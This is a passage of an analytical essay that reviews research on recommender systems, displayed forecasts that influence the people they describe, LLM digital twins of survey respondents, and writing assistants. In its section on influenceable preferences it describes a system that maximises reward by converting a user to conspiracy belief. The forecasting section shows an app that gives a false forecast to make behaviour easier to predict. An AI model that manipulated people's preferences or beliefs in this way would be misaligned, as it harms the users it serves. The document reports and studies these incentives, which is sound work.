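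This noise limits how well any recommender can do on a predictive test. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* calls the lowest error any algorithm could reach the "magic barrier". Suppose each rating is a person's steady opinion plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so even the smallest figure above, 0.56, implies that σ is about 0.39. A system that knew everyone's steady opinion exactly would still miss their next rating by about 0.39 stars. That error could be mistaken for a fault in the user model, although it comes from inconsistency in the person's own ratings.

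Random errors average out. Over 100 ratings, an error of 0.39 stars in each leaves an error of only about 0.04 stars in the average. Collecting more clicks doesn't reduce their bias. If Sam replies mostly to posts that annoy him, a million replies will give a very precise estimate of what he replies to, not what he wants to see. A few honest answers can therefore be more useful than a huge number of clicks, if the answers aren't also biased.

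### Ranking by what users say they want

Platforms have begun to use such answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Meta interrupts a random sample of viewing sessions to ask users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2 percent. It also found 66.1 percent of the videos that users said matched their interests, up from 45.4 percent under the earlier rules.

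Meta then added the model's score to its ranking and tested the new ranking against the old one on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar result from a seven-day test on another short-video platform, where training on questionnaires increased both satisfaction and watch time.

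In these tests, serving what people said they wanted didn't reduce engagement, but the two-selves model is a reason not to read too much into that. Sam could truthfully answer 5 out of 5 for his nineteenth baking video and still wish he had stopped after the tenth, because the question measures whether a video suits him, not whether he is glad to be watching it. We would expect engagement and ratings to rise together if *v* had increased, but their rise doesn't rule out an increase in *p*. A week is also a short time to see whether people eventually give up on an app.

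Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues studied this conflict directly in an earlier experiment (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models to predict each kind of answer. One group of new participants got recommendations based on actual preferences, another got recommendations based on ideal preferences, and a third got a random article. The experiment had 6,488 participants, and the main comparison covered the 2,504 for whom the two kinds of recommendation differed.

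| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who got the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay more for the service and slightly more inclined to use it again. Everyone had to read the article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the results didn't depend on who clicked. However, the effects come from a single article and from what people said immediately after reading it, and someone who has just read tips on personal finance may feel better off without going on to save any money.

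### The question is a frame too

A defender of the partial-frame argument can point out that surveys replace one frame with another. Meta chose to ask about interests and reduced the five possible answers to two, so its model cannot distinguish a mild match from a perfect one if both fall on the same side of the cutoff. Epstein and colleagues described people by 19 values, whether or not those people think about their lives in those terms. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) goes further by using people's answers to a values questionnaire to reorder their own timelines.

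How users are asked may also affect the result. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared a baseline feed with feeds based on users' stated preferences. Participants whose feeds came from an interview preferred them 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent of the time, with no preference in the rest. When participants instead set out their preferences by hand in a structured format, the split was 33 to 28 percent, too close to distinguish from no preference. This suggests that interviews capture preferences that forms miss, but a clear result for one method and an unclear result for the other don't establish that the two differ.

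People may also describe themselves as they would like others to see them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried to reduce this by asking 20 young Americans to design a news feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. Participants valued accuracy and diversity, and judged their feeds more satisfying than one built for engagement. But people may choose more high-mindedly for someone else than for themselves. The study also deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the gap is.

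People's sincere answers about what they want to see may have effects they would not defend. Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline for each person from the ten tweets they said they most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had seen. These timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The simulated timelines reflected readers' wishes more faithfully than Twitter's did, including a wish to hear less from people they disagreed with, though with a larger pool of tweets, readers might have chosen civil ones from the other side.

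Someone who dislikes that result can rank posts by a different standard, but then the ranking no longer reflects the user. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings meant to promote constructive or informative posts. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of these or to the platforms' usual ranking for up to six months around the 2024 American election. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by a small 0.027 standard deviations, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A less divided country may justify those worse experiences, but that justification rests on the public good rather than on what each user asked for.

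### Which self is the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues state openly that the two-selves model includes a value judgement. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences, and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. Sam's nine extra videos are a pure loss in the table because it counts only the reflective self's gains.

Suppose instead that we count the pleasure Sam gets from each extra video, and that it is worth 1.2. Each extra video then adds 0.2 after subtracting the value of his time. With *p* at 0.5, the session is worth 10 + 0.2 = 10.2, and with *p* at 0.9 it is worth 10 + 9 × 0.2 = 11.8. The more gripping videos are now better for him, although his behaviour while watching has not changed. Khambatta and colleagues' participants faced a real version of this choice, since the articles that left them feeling better off were also the ones they enjoyed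 less. Anyone who says that the ideal recommendations served them better has decided that a 0.71-point gain in feeling better off outweighs a 0.50-point loss in enjoyment.

There are good reasons to side with the reflective self much of the time. People act on its preferences when they delete an app or limit their own use, so researchers didn't simply invent it. It can also consider the whole evening, while the impulsive self responds to one video at a time. But people's reflective judgements can be too severe. Someone brought up to think of all rest as laziness might regret an hour of harmless fun, and a platform that accepted this regret as correct would help enforce a rule the person might be happier without.

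A platform can let Sam choose how many videos he wants to watch before the app stops, but it still has to decide when to ask him. He may well say 30 at midnight, when the next cake video is already on the screen, and he may say five at breakfast.

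## A forecast shown to the person it describes

Recommender systems usually don't show users their predictions, but some services do, for example as the number of stars a viewer will probably give a film. People who see a prediction about themselves may react in a way that makes it false. Suppose an app has learned the habits of the woman who sat in her garden instead of ringing her sister, and predicts that she won't ring next Sunday either. If the app shows her this prediction, she may ring to prove it wrong, or decide she is hopeless and give up.

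### MacKay's argument

The British brain researcher Donald MacKay argued in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) that this problem would remain even for an observer who knew everything about her. He supposed for the sake of argument that the brain is a machine, each of whose states follows from the one before. The observer could then work out what she will do. But her beliefs are part of the state of her brain, so coming to believe something new changes it. This leaves the observer with two options:

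- Describe her brain as it will be if she never sees the description. If she read it and believed it, her brain would change and the description would no longer fit.
- Allow for the effect of her believing it. The description is then accurate if she believes it, but not if she doesn't.

She would be wrong to believe the first description, and although she would be right to believe the second, she would be equally right to reject it. MacKay concluded that a person is never unconditionally obliged to believe a forecast of her own free choice, as she is with a forecast of an eclipse, which will happen whatever she believes.

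The argument is weaker for less detailed forecasts. If her sister were in hospital, she might ring regardless of what the app had shown her, and "You will ring on Sunday" would be true whether or not she believed it. MacKay's conclusion matters most for choices that the forecast could change.

Critics can reply that a statement may be true even if the person it describes could not correctly believe it. The observer could seal the first description in an envelope, and when she opened it on Monday she would find that it had been right. Her choice could therefore have been settled all along, which is what worries most people who doubt that choices are free. Rummens and Cuypers, in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), draw a related distinction between an observer outside a deterministic universe, who could in principle predict everything in it, and a predictor inside it, who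 can't always do so. The reply seems to answer MacKay's defence of free will, but it doesn't help an app that is supposed to show her the forecast.

### Forecasts that come true when published

MacKay's second option requires a forecast that is accurate once she believes it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can falsify them, as Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). Two papers from 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election polls and the other Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that some forecast can be published and still come true, as long as people's reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

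They used a theorem from topology, but the proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that the woman rings after the app tells her the chance is *p*. The forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Since *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or more at *p* = 0 and zero or less at *p* = 1. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1.

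Suppose *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, so that higher forecasts encourage her. The only accurate forecast she can be shown is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The app can find it by trial and error. If it starts by showing 0.8, her chance of ringing is 0.6. If it then shows 0.6, her chance is 0.5, and each correction halves the distance to 0.4. But suppose her chance of ringing would have been 0.3 if she had seen no forecast. A hidden forecast of 0.3 and a displayed forecast of 0.4 would then both be accurate, so nobody could tell from the app's accuracy alone that displaying the forecast had made her a third more likely to ring.

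She may also react weakly to forecasts near 0 or 1 and strongly to those in the middle, as with *f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 then come true, but 0.5 is unstable. If the app starts at 0.55 and keeps correcting its forecast, the forecasts rise to 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.98. If it starts at 0.45, they fall towards 0 in the same way. The app will be right whether it tells her she is certain to ring or certain not to. Its choice between these forecasts decides what happens, and no predictive test can show that it chose badly.

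A forecast can therefore be accurate and still influence the person who sees it. In the Pólya urn example, the companion's record likewise matched each person because it had influenced them. To measure the influence of its forecast, the app would have to hide it on some randomly chosen Sundays and compare how often she rang with and without it. The app could also use her own intention to choose which forecast to show. If she has decided to ring her sister, she has a good reason to prefer the forecast of 1, but showing it for that reason would encourage her as well as inform her.

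A contrarian rings if the forecast is below 0.5 and doesn't ring if it is 0.5 or more, so no forecast is accurate for this person. The proof doesn't apply because the reaction jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5. A milder contrarian, with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, has an accurate forecast at 0.5. A similar problem can arise in economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

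### Retraining on the reaction

Developers of prediction software usually know little about how people will react to its predictions, so they retrain their models as new data come in. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the effects of this retraining. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

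In their framework, the data depend on the model in use, and each retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to changes in the model. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions; γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any of the theorem's conditions is not met.

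For a forecast of a single chance, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, where ε is the steepest slope of *f*. The woman's first reaction has a slope of 0.5, so retraining always leads to 0.4. Her other reaction has a slope of 1.5 at its steepest, and where retraining ends up depends on where it starts. The mild contrarian's slope of −1 is just steep enough to fail the condition. Retraining from 0.8 gives 0.2, then 0.8 again, and never reaches 0.5. With the full contrarian, retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

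A stable forecast may not have the smallest error. If we count ringing as 1 and not ringing as 0, the average squared error of a forecast *p* is *f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*². When *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The stable forecast of 0.4 has an error of 0.24, but a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.20. An app built to minimise its error would therefore tell her there is no chance she will ring, although the chance would then be 0.2. The false forecast has a smaller error because it discourages her from ringing, which makes her behaviour easier to predict.

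Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest error on the data that results from its own use. They proved that this model must be close to any stable model when people react weakly. When the model forecasts a single probability, the stable and optimal forecasts differ by at most 2ε, so a slope ε of 0.05 keeps them within 0.1 of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal when reactions are stronger, and gives conditions under which developers can search for the optimal model directly. But "optimal" refers only to the developers' loss, and the woman may well prefer a less predictable life in which she sometimes rings her sister.

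### Calibrated forecasts that help nobody

Reactions often jump where people act on a cutoff. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and a pupil has a 45 percent chance of graduating without help and a 60 percent chance with it. If the school's software predicts less than 50 percent, the pupil gets help and the true chance is 60 percent. If it predicts 50 percent or more, the pupil gets no help and the true chance is 45 percent. Every fixed prediction is therefore inaccurate, even though nobody is trying to defy it.

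Perdomo proved that a forecaster can still be right on average if it chooses between predictions at random, however abruptly people react to them. The forecaster first runs an algorithm that revises its prediction rule after each outcome, then picks one of the accumulated rules at random for each new person. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* rounds. In the school, the software could show a figure just below 0.5 for a third of such pupils and exactly 0.5 for the rest. The first group would get help and graduate at a rate of 0.6, while the rest would graduate at a rate of 0.45. The overall rate would be 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.5, as predicted, but two thirds of the pupils would go without help that would have raised their chances.

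Another example of Perdomo's shows that such predictions can also be uninformative. Suppose that the chance of an event is *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is 0.5 or less, and *p* − 0.01 if *p* is higher. A forecaster who alternates randomly between 0.5 and a figure just above it will pass very demanding tests of calibration. Yet the outcome is always nearly a coin toss, so the forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25 and explain none of the variation. Announcing 0 every time would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then almost never happen.

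### Showing people how much they will like something

Several experiments have measured how far displayed predictions move people's ratings. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had rated before. Most gave similar ratings when they saw no prediction. When the researchers displayed a prediction one point above or below a person's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move towards it. People could also tell when a system was manipulating its predictions.

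These people were remembering old opinions, so they may have used the number to help them remember. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested opinions that people were forming for the first time. The figures here come from an earlier version, the 2011 workshop paper *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

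In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it out of 5. Some saw a supposedly personal prediction that they would give it 1.5 or 4.5, but the researchers had assigned these numbers at random. Those who saw 1.5 before watching gave it 2.78 on average, and those who saw 4.5 gave it 3.48. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. When the researchers described the system as a tentative early version, the averages were 2.83 and 3.08, and the difference was not statistically significant.

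The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. The researchers raised its predictions by 1.5 points for some people and lowered them by 1.5 for others. This produced a gap of 0.52 points, or 0.53 standard deviations, between the two groups' ratings. Relative to the recommender's predictions, people who saw the unaltered prediction gave nearly the same ratings as people who saw none, so there was no sign that seeing it shifted ratings on average.

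In the third experiment, 61 people rated 40 jokes alongside predictions, most of which the researchers had shifted by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of shift. This estimate of the slope of *f* for ratings is well below 1. Suppose someone would rate a joke 3, but the system displays a prediction of 4. We would expect them to rate it about 3.35. The system will record an error of 0.65 instead of 1, and so look more accurate than it is. But if it then predicts 3.35 for an equally funny joke, the rating should be about 3.12, and the mistake gradually disappears as this repeats.

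That recovery depends on the person's taste staying the same. The first experiment gives some reason to think it did, because a prediction shown after the episode had about the same effect as one shown before it. A prediction seen only afterwards can't have changed how much people laughed, so it probably affected how they turned their enjoyment into a rating. But people gave all their ratings immediately after the show or joke, and years of seeing predictions might change what they choose to watch and come to like.

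### When a system can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined what an AI system should aim for if it can change people's preferences. In their main example, a man who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories uses a system that could show them to him. Seeing the first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is then worth 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his rewards as he experiences them will convert him if it can show him at least three, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. He would not have wanted this at the start, but once converted he wants the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

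They compared eight possible aims and found a serious weakness in each:

| What the system maximises | Weakness |
|---|---|
| His reward as he judges it at each moment | It pays to convert him, given enough time |
| His reward as he judges it at the end | It pays to convert him even in a single step |
| His reward as he judged it at the start | It can lock in views he would have outgrown |
| His reward as judged by the preferences he would have had without the system | It gives up on helping him improve on them |
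| His reward at each moment, without altering how his preferences develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| His reward at the next moment only | It can still favour clickbait, which he enjoys now and regrets later |
| His reward as judged by preferences the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which those are |
| An outcome that all his possible preferences rate at least as highly as having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

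We can't tell from the numbers alone which of the man's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the system might be a tutor, and the man might dislike his first piano lesson but come to love playing.

A system can still influence a person when it sticks to his initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to write, and would have to keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop.

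These results describe what a system would do if it pursued its aim perfectly, so they don't show how much existing systems change people. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people often help one another acceptably without solving this problem. The problem still limits what an endorsement test can establish. If the woman stops wanting to ring her sister because the app has told her for months that she never will, she may sincerely agree that the app has understood her.

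## A simulated copy of a survey respondent

A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Start-ups sell twins as substitutes for survey respondents, and some developers hope that twins will eventually negotiate or work on people's behalf. Researchers who test twins normally don't show the twins' answers to the people being modeled, so the answers can't influence what those people say. These studies therefore measure prediction more cleanly than an app that shows users its forecasts can.

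### Building and scoring a twin

Researchers usually simulate a survey respondent without retraining the model. They put the person's earlier answers into the prompt, add new questions and tell the model to answer as that person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Twin-2K-500* for 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions. The researchers withheld the answers to 88 of these questions and had the model predict them. Of these, 48 came from experiments on biases in judgement, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

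On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 if it matches the person and 0 if it doesn't. On a numerical scale, the score is 1 minus the error divided by the range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is 1 out of a possible 6, so the score is 0.833. The twins' average score was 71.7 percent. When the people answered the same questions again some weeks later, their new answers scored 81.7 percent against their first ones. Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives the twins a relative accuracy of 88 percent.

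Park, Zou and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, built twins from interviews instead. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. Each twin predicted its person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later.

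Relative accuracy makes twins sound better than they are. Even random guessing scored 59.2 percent on the Twin-2K-500 questions, which is a relative accuracy of 72 percent. The twins' accuracy was only about 56 percent of the way from random guessing to people's own consistency.

### The ceiling set by inconsistency

No twin could score 100 percent, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. For the same reason, no recommender can predict film ratings exactly. If a woman says yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time she hears it, she will give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The best possible twin always says yes and matches her 90 percent of the time.

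The ceiling on a twin's accuracy can be higher than the retest rate, although researchers often treat the two as equal. They would be equal if people had fixed opinions on 64 percent of questions and tossed a coin on the rest. People would then repeat 82 percent of their answers, and the best possible twin would match the same share (0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82). For yes-or-no questions with independent answers, a retest rate of 82 percent puts the ceiling between 82 and 90 percent.

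Correlations have a ceiling too. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that if a test's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.40, its correlation with anything else can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that retests can also understate how reliably people answered at the time, because some people change their minds between tests.

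Inconsistency seems to account for some of the twins' errors. In the Twin-2K-500 data, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found that the questions people answered least consistently tended to be the hardest for the model.

### The Columbia mega-study

The largest test of twins so far invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back to answer new questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 preregistered studies, meaning that they published their plans before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared these twins with models that had less information:

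| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant. Most of the twins' accuracy did not come from information about the individual. They beat random answers by 0.119, and a model given no information about the person beat random answers by 0.105.

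The 500 answers did more for the correlation, which measures whether the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. Accuracy can be high when this correlation is zero. Suppose four people rate their trust in banks at 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Twins' answers | Average error | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0.92 | None |
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

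The first set of twins is more accurate but doesn't distinguish between people. A bank looking for its most distrustful customers would do better with the second set, which ranks everyone in the right order despite being wrong about each of them. For one outcome in the mega-study, how far people felt a lack of control, the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

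### Correlating across questions or across people

Peng and colleagues note that the interview study reported much higher correlations than theirs, but calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose Ann rates her enjoyment of holidays, cooking and queuing at 7, 4 and 2, and Ben rates his at 6, 5 and 1. A model that predicts 6, 4 and 2 for everyone correlates with Ann's answers at 0.99 and with Ben's at 0.94, because nearly everyone enjoys holidays more than queuing. But the model gives Ann and Ben the same answer on any one question, so its answers have no correlation with theirs across people.

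Both calculations are valid, but they test different things. Correlating across questions tests whether a twin reproduces the overall pattern of a person's answers, much of which that person shares with everybody else, while correlating across people tests whether the twin has captured what distinguishes them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data with several newer models. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half of the tasks, no better than chance.

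Zhang and Ma also tested whether items on a personality questionnaire relate to the underlying traits as strongly in twins as in people. None of the models passed, and more than half of the items differed. A twin and a person with the same extraversion score may therefore have given different patterns of answers, so researchers can't assume the score means the same thing for both.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tests whether twins are individual by randomly reassigning their predictions to other participants and scoring them again. If the scores hardly fall, the predictions were not specific to the person each twin was meant to copy.

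### Five distortions, and twins that reduce them

Peng and colleagues found five ways their twins differed systematically from people. Since then, the interview team has rebuilt its twins with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and given them survey answers as well as interviews. The revised paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, includes tests for similar problems.

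| Distortion | Mega-study | Rebuilt interview twins |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of 164 outcomes | The spread of answers was 87 percent of the real one, up from 70 percent with demographics only |
| Stereotyping | Full twins were closer to demographic twins (average gap 0.132) than to their own people (0.252) | Twins agreed with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, by 3.6 points |
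| Uneven accuracy | Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income | Gaps by education and income were no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | Twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than people did | Almost no liberal or conservative lean |
| Too much rationality | Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers | No improvement in games played for money |

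The rebuilt twins matched 72.8 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, while people matched 79.5 percent of their own answers when they answered again. Always giving the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent, so the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions matched 75.2 percent.

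These twins are clearly better, but the results don't overturn the mega-study. The General Social Survey covers familiar topics such as religion and politics, which often come up in an interview about someone's life. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Many of the mega-study's questions, by contrast, were new. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on them, but changing the model didn't help much, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232. Some of the interview team have founded a company that sells simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected its data before that.

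Self-reports helped least when people had real money at stake. The rebuilt twins were good at predicting what people said about themselves, but in five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28.

The twins also responded too rationally to questions about knowledge and risk. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, and 98.8 percent of twins correctly answered 54. The researchers also asked about a vaccine that kills 5 percent of those who take it but prevents a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing them. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of twins.

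### Predicting the second half of an autobiography

Most twins work from a person's answers. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) tried instead to capture how a person reasons, and applied the split-autobiography test used on Fukuzawa to 14 authors, from Saint Augustine to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. Software condensed the first half of each book into an account of about 5,000 words, which a language model used to make predictions about the second half. Five other models scored each prediction from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (the specific outcome).

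For the nine authors whom the model knew least about, the account raised the average score by 0.68 points compared with giving the model nothing, and the full first half of the book raised it by 0.91. The account kept about three quarters of the benefit at roughly a twenty-fifth of the length. But the authors' own words did better alone, so the result gives little support to the idea that an account of someone's reasoning supplies what their words lack.

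Gulaya also gave the model accounts of the wrong person. Across all 14 authors, the right account raised scores by 0.35 points, a randomly chosen author's account raised them by 0.15, and a deliberately mismatched account lowered them by 0.25. So the content matters, but a randomly chosen author's account provided over two fifths of the average benefit.

Part of the benefit may also come from the scoring. A refusal earns 1 and a wrong prediction earns 2, so a model that stops refusing gains a point even if it predicts the author's answer wrongly. With the extracted facts and the account, hedged or refused answers fell from 41.2 percent to 0.4 percent.

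Autobiographies are weak evidence of how people behave. Rousseau, one of the 14, chose which episodes to include and how to explain them, so a model could score well by learning how he presented himself. His story may also be more consistent than his life, which would make the second half easier to predict. Three of the books are translations, which may add the translator's habits to the author's. Language models also wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers, and no person checked the scores.

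The accounts are somewhat unstable. When Gulaya reran the software on the same facts about three of the authors, the benefit for Augustine changed from slightly positive to negative in two of three attempts. A living person could at least read the different versions and say which was most accurate.

### Limits in principle and limits of method

People's inconsistency limits, in principle, how accurately a twin can predict their answers, but it can't explain most of the mega-study's poor result. For a perfect twin to reach a correlation of only 0.20, people would have to answer almost at random, with their own answers correlating at about 0.04 from one occasion to the next (0.20² = 0.04).

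The information in the 500 answers is a tighter limit. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, then used it to predict the other participants' answers from their earlier ones. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new questions, yet they did about as well as the program trained on 180 people. Better use of the same data might therefore raise the twins' correlation somewhat, but a large improvement would probably need different data, such as records of what people do.

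Adding more data of the same kind seems to help little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy for twins built from interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted purchases better with less data. Using seven survey questions about restraint in spending and liking for unusual brands, with rules for when each mattered, they matched 62.3 percent of people's choices, against 57.3 percent with the full survey record. Both figures are far below the 85 percent rate at which people matched their own choices.

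A long record may even make a twin more stereotypical. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that twins given up to 500 answers were easier to predict from a few profile variables than the people they represented.

Other failures seem to come from how developers currently train models. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the basic versions of the Qwen models predicted people better with each generation, while the versions trained as assistants fell further behind the basic ones. Models also differ in how many human biases they reproduce. Zhang and Ma found that most reproduced between five and seven of 16, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. Models may reproduce some biases because they remember famous experiments, since the mega-study's twins showed a strong bias towards default options in a classic test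 but not in a new one.

The researchers chose which 500 questions to ask, and the answers revealed little about many of the new outcomes. The observer's frame matters in this ordinary sense, but the evidence doesn't show that twins fail because every observer has a frame, or that an accurate twin is impossible.

### What matching answers leaves out

A model can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about all the people who most need an individual model. If 90 of 100 people want a window seat, a travel agent who books one for everyone is 90 percent accurate and wrong about every person who wanted the aisle. A twin that acts for someone has to be right about the ways that person differs from most people, and an average score gives little weight to those differences.

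Even perfect prediction would not establish what a person wants. A twin could predict that Sam will eat cake and regret it without showing whether the regret is sincere. Survey answers are also more about opinions and hypothetical choices than intentions, so a twin can reflect that Sam values his health without indicating whether he has decided to change his diet.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether a twin could stand in for its person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that predicting held-back answers doesn't establish how many real respondents a researcher could do without. A twin that matches someone's first answer also counts as correct even if they later changed their mind after thinking it over.

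An endorsement test would show people their twins' answers and let them object. Someone who refused the vaccine might see that their twin accepted it and decide the twin was right, since the vaccine halves the risk of death. Another person who refused might still object, because they think dying from a vaccine they chose to take is worse than dying from a flu they happened to catch. Both twins fail the predictive test, though only the second person would reject their twin's answer.

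## A writing assistant told to change as little as possible

A writing assistant should have an easier task than a digital twin, because the person's meaning is already on the page. If the writer asks only for grammar corrections, the writer, rather than the observer, sets the standard for what to change. The assistant could meet that request by fixing the errors and leaving everything else alone.

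### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, for example to look for arguments or get comments on a draft. The other 27 had it write a large part of the essay.

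A second model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 40 percent would become about 68 percent. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone.

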